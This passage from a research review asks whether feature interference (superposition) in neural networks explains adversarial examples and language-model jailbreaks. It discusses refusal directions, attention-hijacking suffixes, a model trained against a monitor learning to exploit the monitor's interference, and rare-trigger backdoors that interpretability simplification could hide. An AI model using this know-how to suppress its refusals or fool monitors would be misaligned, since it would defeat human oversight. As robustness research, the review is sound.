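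*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, incomplete requests and requests beyond a model's abilities. Most pairs had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were nearly perpendicular. Adding any of the directions nevertheless made the model refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly affected how it worded the refusal. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused about 30–50% of incomplete and unsupported requests.

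The directions may have had such similar effects because many of the same SAE features were active in different kinds of refusal. This overlap seems useful, because the directions share a function. It is not evidence that unrelated features cause false readings.

Other studies changed the weights. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) added a refusal direction to every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, which made models more resistant to jailbreaks with little loss of usefulness. Wollschläger and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which removing safety-critical neurons made models less robust. Both results show that the strength of refusal matters, but they don't single out interference as the cause of jailbreaks, because a stronger refusal signal would be harder to overcome by any means.

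Jailbreak tests on compressed models would be hard to interpret as evidence about the hypothesis. Pruning, which deletes weights or neurons, can remove both features and the capacity to represent them, so it could either increase or reduce interference. Quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely, adds small errors to every readout without changing the number of features or dimensions. If a compressed model were easier to jailbreak, the cause might be damage to its safety training rather than more interference.

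### Steering with unrelated features

Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct test in language models in *Signal in the Noise*. They used SAEs to find pairs of features in two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small, whose directions overlapped although their descriptions had little in common. They then added one feature's direction to the activations and measured whether the model's next-word predictions moved towards words associated with the other.

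The predictions moved further when the overlap was larger. This is partly automatic, because adding a direction with an overlap of 0.4 raises the other feature's readout by 0.4 times the amount added. The result is still informative because later layers did not remove the effect before it reached the output.

Two other versions of the experiment were less favourable to the hypothesis. In one, Gong and colleagues computed gradients for words associated with each feature and steered the model along them. The effects were about ten times larger but hardly depended on the overlap, and gradients from unrelated features worked better than those from the target feature. In the other, they put text that activated one feature at the start of the prompt. This method is the closest to what an attacker can do, but its effect was only about a tenth as large as that of changing the activations directly.

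The text was then tested on larger models by measuring how often a word of the target type rose into the 30 most likely predictions. The gap was largest for science words in Llama 3.1 70B, where the rate was 48.2% with text from strongly overlapping features, 43.6% with text from weakly overlapping ones and 42.2% with random text. Across three types of word and three larger models, text from strongly overlapping features gave rates 0.3 to 6.0 percentage points higher than random text. In two of these nine comparisons, text from weakly overlapping features gave an even higher rate. For several other types of word, the pattern did not carry over clearly to the larger models.

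It is also unclear whether the features were really unrelated. Gong and colleagues measured the overlaps in the small models, so the effect in larger models depends on those models having the same overlapping pairs. Accidental interference should vary between models, as it did when Olah and colleagues trained two toy networks from different starting points. Pairs that recur across models are more likely to reflect something in the data. Gong and colleagues also asked GPT-5-mini which of two feature pairs was more closely related, where one pair overlapped strongly and the other weakly, but the descriptions within each pair were equally dissimilar. It chose the strongly overlapping pair 64% of the time.

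This study shows that pushing one feature can shift predictions about another, though only slightly when the push comes from text. It did not test refusal, and a few points' difference in which words reach the top 30 is a much smaller effect than making a model abandon its safety training.

### Other explanations for jailbreaks

The best-known explanation of jailbreaks comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which describes two ways safety training can fail. First, developers also train models to continue text plausibly and follow instructions, and a prompt can make refusing conflict with those goals. Second, safety training can generalise less widely than the model's abilities. For example, a model may have learned to understand an unusual language or encoding from its training set without ever seeing a refusal in that form.

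Neither failure requires superposition. A model with a separate dimension for every feature could still have learned to give instructions too much weight relative to safety, or not have learned to refuse harmful requests in an unusual encoding. These explanations also cover role-play and persuasion jailbreaks, which interference does not explain well.

Examining a model's internal representations can help distinguish these explanations. *Minionese* reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and that models can still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. Competing goals or interference with the refusal direction could cause this. If safety training had instead failed to generalise to the prompt, the model might not represent the request as harmful.

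*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* describes another possible mechanism, competition for attention. An attention head gives each token a score s and a weight proportional to eˢ, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a head that helps trigger refusal divides its attention equally among ten tokens of a harmful request, each with a score of 0. If an attacker adds 20 tokens with a score of 1, the request's share of the attention falls from 100% to about 16%. The head's refusal signal could therefore shrink to about a sixth even if no features overlap.

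Researchers could intervene on attention to test whether a jailbreak string suppresses refusal by drawing attention away from the request or by causing interference between features. If restoring the request's share of attention brought back the refusal, lost attention would be the better explanation. If the string still suppressed refusal, its features might be interfering with the refusal readout. Both could contribute to the same attack, since a string has to attract attention before its features can interfere at the position where the model decides how to respond.

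### The missing experiment

To test directly whether interference causes jailbreaks, researchers would have to change how much refusal features overlap with other features while keeping everything else as similar as possible. Widening the residual stream would not be enough, because it would also give the model more capacity.

A better experiment would start with a model that reliably refuses plain harmful requests. Researchers would identify the readout that controls refusal, then adjust the model to reduce that readout's overlap with unrelated features. Madl has already done something similar with output directions in research on trait transfer. A control model would receive changes of the same size in random directions. The two models should have the same average loss, refuse plain requests equally often and have equally strong refusal signals.

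The researchers would then have to search for new strings against each model, using the same amount of computation for each. Reusing old strings would be misleading, because an optimised string may stop working after almost any change to the model. The researchers would also test both models with a fixed set of role-play and persuasion prompts.

If optimised strings work by exploiting interference, the model with less overlap should resist them better than the control but be about equally vulnerable to role-play. If it resists both better, the adjustment probably strengthened refusal in general. If the models are equally vulnerable to both, the overlaps the researchers removed were not an important cause. Repeating the experiment at several levels of overlap would show whether the attacks' success rate changes steadily with interference.

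### Does interference matter for alignment?

Even if interference helps attackers, it may have little effect on whether a model has the goals its developers intended. Olah and colleagues think this is likely because they regard interference weights as essentially noise. If researchers expanded a model so that each connection between features had its own adjustable weight, further training would remove the interference weights. A lasting tendency to deceive people would presumably need many connections that work together, which noise is unlikely to produce.

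The question also matters to people who study a model's internals, because they would have far fewer connections to explain if they could ignore interference weights when looking for dangerous goals. Olah and colleagues suggest that whether a whole model can be understood this way may depend on the answer.

They are not fully convinced by their own argument and write that it "warrants serious scrutiny". They also admit that further training would not remove interference weights as neatly as they first suggest. Real features are rarely perfectly separated, so a connection that looks like noise may be slightly useful. An expanded model might also learn new connections or rearrange its features.

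The one-layer language model that Turner and colleagues studied partly supports the argument. In each of its six kinds of connection, the most effective helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. But they measured this on ordinary text, and the model was far too small to have anything like a plan.

Unusual inputs can come from training as well as from attackers. Suppose developers use a second model to monitor the first and reward the first for outputs that the monitor approves. The first model could then learn to produce outputs that exploit interference in the monitor, even though nobody set out to attack it. Wilkinson and Anley similarly argue that safety engineers may accept a risk because it requires several improbable events at once, but that an adversary can make those events happen together.

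Overlap can also affect what a model learns and help determine which preference it expresses. In new tests on the model that had picked up a teacher's preference for a name, Madl replaced the name's output direction with substitutes that overlapped with its neighbours by chosen amounts. The model gave the name a higher probability as the overlap increased, until the substitute became almost indistinguishable from those neighbours. In an unaltered model, though, some of this overlap probably reflects related meanings.

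The most serious objection is that researchers identify interference weights by their effect on ordinary text, while a dangerous behaviour may appear only in situations absent from that text. Turner and colleagues estimated each weight's effectiveness from about 537 million tokens. Suppose a weight of 2 has an effect only after a certain trigger, where it acts on an output with a probability of 50%. If the trigger occurs five times in those tokens, the weight's effectiveness is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, six times the cut-off they used to remove 85% of the weights, so they would keep it. If the trigger never occurs, the effectiveness is zero and they would remove the weight along with the noise.

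Researchers could test how seriously ignoring interference weights can mislead them by training a small model to behave harmfully after a rare trigger, then removing the weights that appear to be interference without using any text that contains the trigger. If the harmful behaviour disappeared from the simplified model but remained in the original, the simplification would have hidden behaviour that alignment researchers need to find.

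## Would reducing interference help, and at what cost?

Researchers can reduce interference by giving a network more dimensions, training it on attacks, penalising overlap between its features, or setting most of its weights to zero. Less overlap made attacks far less successful in toy networks, but it made almost no difference in the closest experiment on photographs, which widened the last layer of a vision transformer. The drawbacks range from losing a fraction of a percentage point of accuracy to a thousandfold increase in computation.

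### Wider models

Widening a layer makes it harder to attack only if the network does not use the new dimensions to store proportionally more features. In the earlier example, a layer holds 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, with 20 features active at once. An absent feature typically gets a false reading of about 0.13, and an attacker who changes the feature strengths by a vector of length e can move a readout by up to 3.2e. If the layer grows to 4,000 dimensions and keeps the same 10,000 features, these figures fall to 0.05 and 1.6e. If it also grows to 40,000 features, the typical false reading is still lower than in the original layer, at 0.07, so the network would make fewer errors on ordinary inputs, but an attacker could again move a readout by up to 3.2e.

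Stevinson and colleagues suspect that language models grow in this way, because text contains a long tail of useful concepts and a larger model can learn more of them. They point out that larger models need larger SAEs, but SAE size is weak evidence of how many features a network has.

Increasing a model's size seems to add little robustness on its own. Stevinson and colleagues cite Howe and colleagues (2025) as finding that larger language models tend to resist attacks better, but describe the effect as weak. Size helps more clearly when researchers also use adversarial training, though mostly against the type of attack used in that training.

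Adversarial training works much better on larger image classifiers. Madry and colleagues (2018) trained networks of different sizes to resist attacks on MNIST's handwritten digits. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, read from those results that accuracy under attack jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. They add that in several other studies, increasing size improved robustness more than ordinary accuracy. A network therefore seems to need to be large to benefit from adversarial training, but size does not replace the training. These results don't show that the larger networks resisted attacks because their features overlapped less.

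Huang and colleagues (2022) found that deep, narrow networks tended to be more robust than shallow, wide ones. One critic of the superposition account argued that this finding contradicts it, because narrow layers should have to pack their features more tightly. A defender replied that two networks with the same features and number of neurons should have about the same amount of superposition, whatever their shape. The critic answered that if a layer has to carry a fixed amount of information about the input, a narrow layer must carry more of it per neuron.

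Who is right depends on whether every layer has to hold the same features. Suppose one network has three layers of 400 neurons and another has twelve layers of 100. If they use 2,400 features and each feature matters in only one layer, the wide network holds 800 features per layer and the narrow one holds 200, so both have two features per neuron. If instead 800 features have to pass through every layer, the wide network has two features per neuron and the narrow one has eight. The objection holds only in the second case. Even then, depth might improve robustness for another reason and hide the effect of the extra overlap. Someone would have to measure overlap in deep and shallow networks of equal accuracy to settle this.

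### Adversarial training

Adversarial training reduced superposition in toy networks and a disputed proxy for superposition in ResNet-18. It also requires extra computation and makes networks less accurate on clean inputs. Gorton and Lewis interpret the lower accuracy as a loss of capacity, because a network that reduces the overlap between its features has to represent fewer of them. They suggest, only as an intuition, that ordinary training minimises average interference while adversarial training minimises worst-case interference.

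A rough calculation suggests how much capacity a network might have to give up. Suppose a layer stores r features per dimension, with directions of length 1 spread evenly, and a fully present feature has strength 1. An attacker who changes the strengths by a vector of length e can raise the readout of an absent feature to e√r and lower the readout of a present one to 1 − e√r. A bias can tell the two apart only if the first number is smaller than the second, which requires

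r < 1/(4e²)

A layer that has to withstand changes of length 0.1 can therefore hold up to 25 features per dimension. At 0.2 the limit is about six, and at 0.5 it is one, which leaves no room for superposition. Doubling the size of the attack divides the limit by four. The real limits would be lower, because the calculation ignores interference from other features that are already active. Still, the calculation fits Elhage and colleagues' finding that only very large attacks removed superposition completely.

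Dropping features can be a poor choice even when the goal is robustness. In the toy classification task with six classes and two dimensions, a network that represented only two classes would classify at most half of the clean inputs correctly, even if it guessed a third class whenever it detected neither. That accuracy is no higher than what the overlapping networks achieved under attack.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) suggests a different reason for the lost accuracy. If ordinary networks rely on patterns that are informative but fragile, a robust network has to ignore those patterns, and it will lose accuracy even if every feature has its own dimension. In that case, part of the drop in accuracy should remain however wide the network is, whereas a drop caused by lost capacity should shrink towards zero as the network gets wider.

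Existing results do not clearly favour either explanation. The weak features that Elimadi's toy networks dropped both took up capacity and were easy to fake, so either property could explain why they were dropped. Bereska and colleagues found that networks with spare capacity could gain features during adversarial training. This suggests that robustness does not always require fewer features, and that such networks may learn new features to replace those that are no longer reliable.

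### Training for separate features

A more direct approach is to add a penalty to the training loss that grows with the overlap between features, such as the sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ)² over all pairs of directions. If the layer has at least as many dimensions as features, the penalty can make all the directions perpendicular. Otherwise there is a floor. For n vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, the average squared overlap between different vectors is at least

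(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

For 10,000 unit-length feature vectors in 1,000 dimensions, the average squared overlap cannot fall below 0.0009. Random directions already average 0.001, so a penalty on overlap could reduce it by only about a tenth. Going lower would require the network to shorten some vectors or drop features. In the ViTs with a two-dimensional bottleneck, the average overlap of 0.61 matched that of ten directions evenly spaced around a plane, so a penalty would probably have achieved little there.

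A penalty could be more useful if it applied only to the overlaps that matter most. For example, it could keep a model's refusal readout perpendicular to unrelated features and let those features overlap more with each other. The total overlap would hardly change, but an attacker would have less interference to exploit in the refusal readout.

Stevinson and colleagues cite Wiedeman and Wang (2022), who found that decorrelating the features of networks made attacks transfer less often between them. Less transfer protects against attackers who have to design their attacks on a different network, but it doesn't show that the networks resist attacks designed for them. Gorton and Lewis cite two other studies in which training for disentangled representations improved robustness, but disentangling can change what a network represents as well as how much its features overlap.

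In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether image classifiers are more robust when their features are monosemantic, meaning that each output responds to one kind of thing. They used a ResNet-18 trained without labels to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image and different outputs for different images. They obtained monosemantic features either by setting the network's negative outputs to zero during training, which led each output to respond mostly to a single class, or by training an SAE on the finished network. They then froze the features and trained a linear classifier on them.

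Monosemantic features reduced accuracy by 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points when the training labels were correct, but improved it when many labels were wrong. In one test on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, 90% of the labels were replaced with random wrong ones. Each wrong label appeared on less than 1% of a class's images, so the right label was still the most common. Accuracy was 34.4% with ordinary features, 45.9% with SAE features and 48.1% with features from non-negative training. Monosemantic features also helped on sketches, stylised pictures and images with added noise, and they helped more as the noise got stronger.

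These results are encouraging for robustness in general, but they are only loosely related to interference. Zhang and colleagues did not measure overlap between features, and they tested random noise rather than adversarial attacks. A wrong training label is also a different problem from a false reading inside a network.

Their theoretical argument is also weaker than it looks, because its measure of class separation depends on the units of the feature. In their setup, a network must tell which of two features is stronger, and the features share one dimension. A network without superposition keeps only x₁, while one with superposition keeps x₁ − x₂. Zhang and colleagues prove that once a quarter of the labels are wrong, x₁ alone separates the classes better by their measure, which divides the distance between the class averages by the product of two standard deviations.

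Accuracy leads to the opposite conclusion. The sign of x₁ − x₂ always gives the right answer, whereas the best rule based on x₁ alone is right about 77% of the time at the chosen sparsity. Wrong labels make the best rule harder to learn but don't change which rule is best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a small test of language-model safety, since fine-tuning a chat model on a harmless task can weaken its safety training. They changed LoRA so that its added weights produced sparser updates. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to classify sentence sentiment, its average harmfulness score rose from 4.83 to 7.90 with ordinary LoRA but fell to 3.53 with the sparse version. When they fine-tuned it to follow instructions, the scores were almost the same, at 6.12 and 6.04. The test measured how much safety training the model lost by accident, not how well it resisted jailbreaks.

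### Sparse weights

In 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI took a more drastic approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which discouraged spreading a concept across many channels.

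They measured interpretability with 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without making it fail. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model with the same overall loss.

Making a model sparser reduces its capability, but making it larger partly offsets this. When Gao and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed and set more of them to zero, the circuits became simpler and the loss rose. When they instead made the model larger and kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, both interpretability and capability improved. However, a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. The researchers also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero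 weights, and they do not expect sparse models to match the most capable dense ones.

Small circuits suggest that tasks share fewer parts of the network, but circuit size does not measure how much features overlap. Some concepts were still spread over several neurons or channels, and Gao and colleagues think a little superposition may always be useful.

Making directions sparse also does not by itself reduce the total overlap. Suppose each of 10,000 features has a direction with ten nonzero entries of equal size, placed at random in 1,000 dimensions. About 90% of pairs then share no dimension and do not interfere. Most of the other pairs share one dimension and overlap by 0.1, about three times the typical overlap between dense directions. The average squared overlap is still about 0.001, so an attacker who can change the strengths by a vector of length e can still move a readout by roughly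 3.2e. Sparsity would help more against an attacker who can change every strength by up to e. The maximum change in the readout would then fall from about 300e to about 100e, because fewer features contribute.

Gao and colleagues fooled a sparse model by studying one of its circuits, though their main experiments did not compare sparse and dense models under attack. The model had to close a list with one bracket or, if the list was nested, with two. It detected opening brackets, averaged this signal over the preceding text and treated a high average as a sign of nesting. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment raised the average, and the model closed a simple list with two brackets. A very long nested list lowered the average, since two opening brackets give 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.02 over 100, and the model closed the list with one bracket.

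In both cases the model detected the brackets correctly but failed because averaging is a poor way to measure nesting. Separating a network's features would not remove this kind of error, though it made these errors much easier to find.

### Why overlap pays

These methods work against a strong incentive, because overlapping features make a network more accurate. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that superposition helps to explain why language models improve so steadily with size. ("Robust" in their title describes the reliability of this trend, not resistance to attack.)

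The experiment used a version of the 2022 toy network in which some features were much more common than others, and controlled superposition through weight decay. Strong weight decay shrank the vectors of rare features to almost nothing, so the network represented only the common ones. Reversing weight decay pushed every vector towards length 1, so the network represented nearly all the features, with overlap between them.

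Without much superposition, the loss comes from the features that the network ignores, so it depends on how common those features are. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only about 13%. With strong superposition, the loss comes from interference. The average squared overlap between directions in m dimensions is about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the loss. This halving held for a wide range of feature frequencies. At a given width, the networks with more superposition had a lower loss.

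Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and measured the overlap between the output directions. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. They also fitted the models' loss with the formula

L = C/mᵃ + L₀

where L₀ is the part of the loss that does not depend on the model's size. The fitted exponent a was 0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. Doubling the width therefore removed about 47% of the part that depends on size.

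Shi and colleagues caution that these measurements cover only the output layer and do not show what determines the loss in the rest of the network. Larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, and Liu and colleagues accept that depth contributes to the trend. They suggest that the contributions of width and depth happen to shrink at similar rates, but they do not know how the loss depends on depth.

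Liu and colleagues recommend encouraging superposition as a way for small models to match larger ones. They point to designs such as nGPT, which keeps its vectors at length 1 and trains faster. The interference hypothesis implies that such models might be easier to attack. The scaling results cannot settle whether they are, because the loss reflects interference on ordinary text, which can fall while worst-case interference stays the same.

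### How many parameters a smooth network needs

A theorem by Bubeck and Sellke gives a separate reason to expect robustness to require larger networks. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. If L is 10, an input change of length 0.1 can move the output by at most 1.

Suppose a network with p parameters learns from n examples with d dimensions each, and the labels contain some noise that the inputs cannot predict. If the network fits the labels more closely than this noise should allow, then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

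L ≥ √(nd/p)

A network can fit n examples with about n parameters, but its Lipschitz constant is then at least about √d. Lowering this constant to about 1 requires around nd parameters, d times as many.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes a smooth function take nearly the same value on almost all inputs. The chance that any particular smooth function matches all n noisy labels is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can produce roughly eᵖ meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above. Bubeck and Sellke also describe functions that come close to this limit, so the bound cannot be improved much.

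They compared the theorem with the MNIST results but warned that the comparison was highly speculative. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, and the images probably vary along far fewer than 784 dimensions. If the effective number is between 15 and 150, a robust network should need 1 million to 10 million parameters. The networks in the experiments became robust with 200,000 to 3 million. The same reasoning suggests that a robust ImageNet classifier would need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as the robustly trained networks of 2021 had.

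Later work extended the theorem to more kinds of data and to other losses. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) proved a weaker limit of √(n/p) that holds for any distribution of bounded data. They also proved that L must sometimes be at least proportional to n^(1/d), however large the network is. With a million examples in three dimensions, n^(1/d) is 100, because the examples are so crowded that some with different labels lie very close together. With 60,000 examples in 15 dimensions it is only about 2, so this limit would hardly matter for MNIST. Bubeck and Sellke worked mainly with squared error, but according to *Does Order Matter* (2026), Das and colleagues have since generalised such results to losses common in classification.

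The theorem supports the general idea that small networks cannot be both accurate and robust, but it does not involve features or overlap. It sets a minimum number of parameters, which a network can reach by becoming deeper without becoming wider. A network that meets this minimum can still store far more features than it has dimensions and be easy to attack. The theorem also applies only to networks that fit the noise in their training data, so a developer might avoid the requirement by stopping training earlier.

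### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Gorton and Lewis conclude that if superposition is a primary cause of adversarial examples, the trade-off between capability and robustness is "fundamental and unavoidable". In their view, superposition lets a network imitate a much larger sparse network, and a robust network has to give up that advantage.

The limit of 1/(4e²) features per dimension supports this conclusion, but only for independent features with evenly spread directions. The arrangement of features also seems to matter, as suggested by Gorton and Lewis's results, such as the dip in vulnerability for opposite pairs. A network might therefore gain some robustness by rearranging its features without dropping any.

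Correlations between features can ease the trade-off further by allowing the helpful interference that Prieto and colleagues described. Suppose "December" and "Christmas" always appear in the same passages, and a layer stores both in one dimension, using the same vector of length 0.71 for each. Each readout is then half the sum of the two words' strengths. When both words are present, each readout is ½ + ½ = 1, with half of the correct answer coming from interference. An attacker who changes the strengths by a vector of length e can move a readout by at most 0.71e, compared with e if each word had its own dimension.

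This advantage grows with the number of features. If the data vary along only m directions, a layer with m dimensions can recover all n features using vectors whose squared lengths add up to m, instead of about n for independent features. An attacker can then typically move a readout by e√(m/n) instead of e√(n/m), which is 0.32e instead of 3.2e for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions. On such data, a layer could hold ten features per dimension and resist small changes better than a layer with no superposition.

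Constructive interference causes errors when features that usually occur together appear separately. If a passage contains "December" but not "Christmas", both readouts are ½, so the network underestimates "December" and partly detects "Christmas". Constructive interference could therefore make a network harder to disturb with small changes but more likely to fail on unusual, genuine inputs.

Prieto and colleagues note that real text has strong correlations but is not confined to a small number of directions, so networks have to combine constructive interference with biases and ReLUs that suppress the remaining interference. When they compressed 10,000 words into 200 dimensions, related words formed distinct clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but weight decay restored them.

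Weight decay is an unreliable way to reduce interference. It removed rare features from Liu and colleagues' toy networks, but in Prieto and colleagues' toy networks it favoured overlap between related words, because overlap needs smaller weights. It also crowded the ViTs' features into fewer dimensions, probably because a classifier that dropped one of its ten classes to reduce its weights would make many errors.

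Weight decay could still be useful for testing the hypothesis in toy networks. Liu and colleagues used it to change the amount of superposition without changing the data or the width of the network, whereas earlier experiments on adversarial attacks changed one or the other. Researchers could attack networks trained this way to measure how much robustness the network loses with each additional feature, then repeat the experiment with correlated features to measure how much of that loss a better arrangement of features avoids.

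The table compares the main results. "Not reported" refers only to the experiments in that row, since other researchers may have made the measurement.

| Change | Did interference fall? | Did resistance to attack rise? | Cost in capability or computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More dimensions in toy classifiers (Stevinson and colleagues) | Yes, to zero with one dimension per class | Yes, until no attack succeeded | No loss of accuracy, but more dimensions |
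| Wider last layer in ViTs (Stevinson and colleagues) | Yes, average overlap fell from 0.61 to 0.12 | Barely, from 11.5% to 13.8% accuracy | None; clean accuracy rose |
| Larger language models (Howe and colleagues) | Not reported | Slightly | More computation |
| Adversarial training in toy networks (Gorton and Lewis; Elimadi) | Yes | Yes | Weak features lost |
| Adversarial training in ResNet-18 (Gorton and Lewis) | Unclear; only a proxy fell | Yes | Size of accuracy loss not reported |
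| Monosemantic features in ResNet-18 (Zhang and colleagues) | Not reported | Not reported; accuracy rose under random noise | 0.1 to 1.7 points of clean accuracy |
| Sparse weights in language models (Gao and colleagues) | Not reported; circuits were 16 times smaller | Not reported in the main experiments | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
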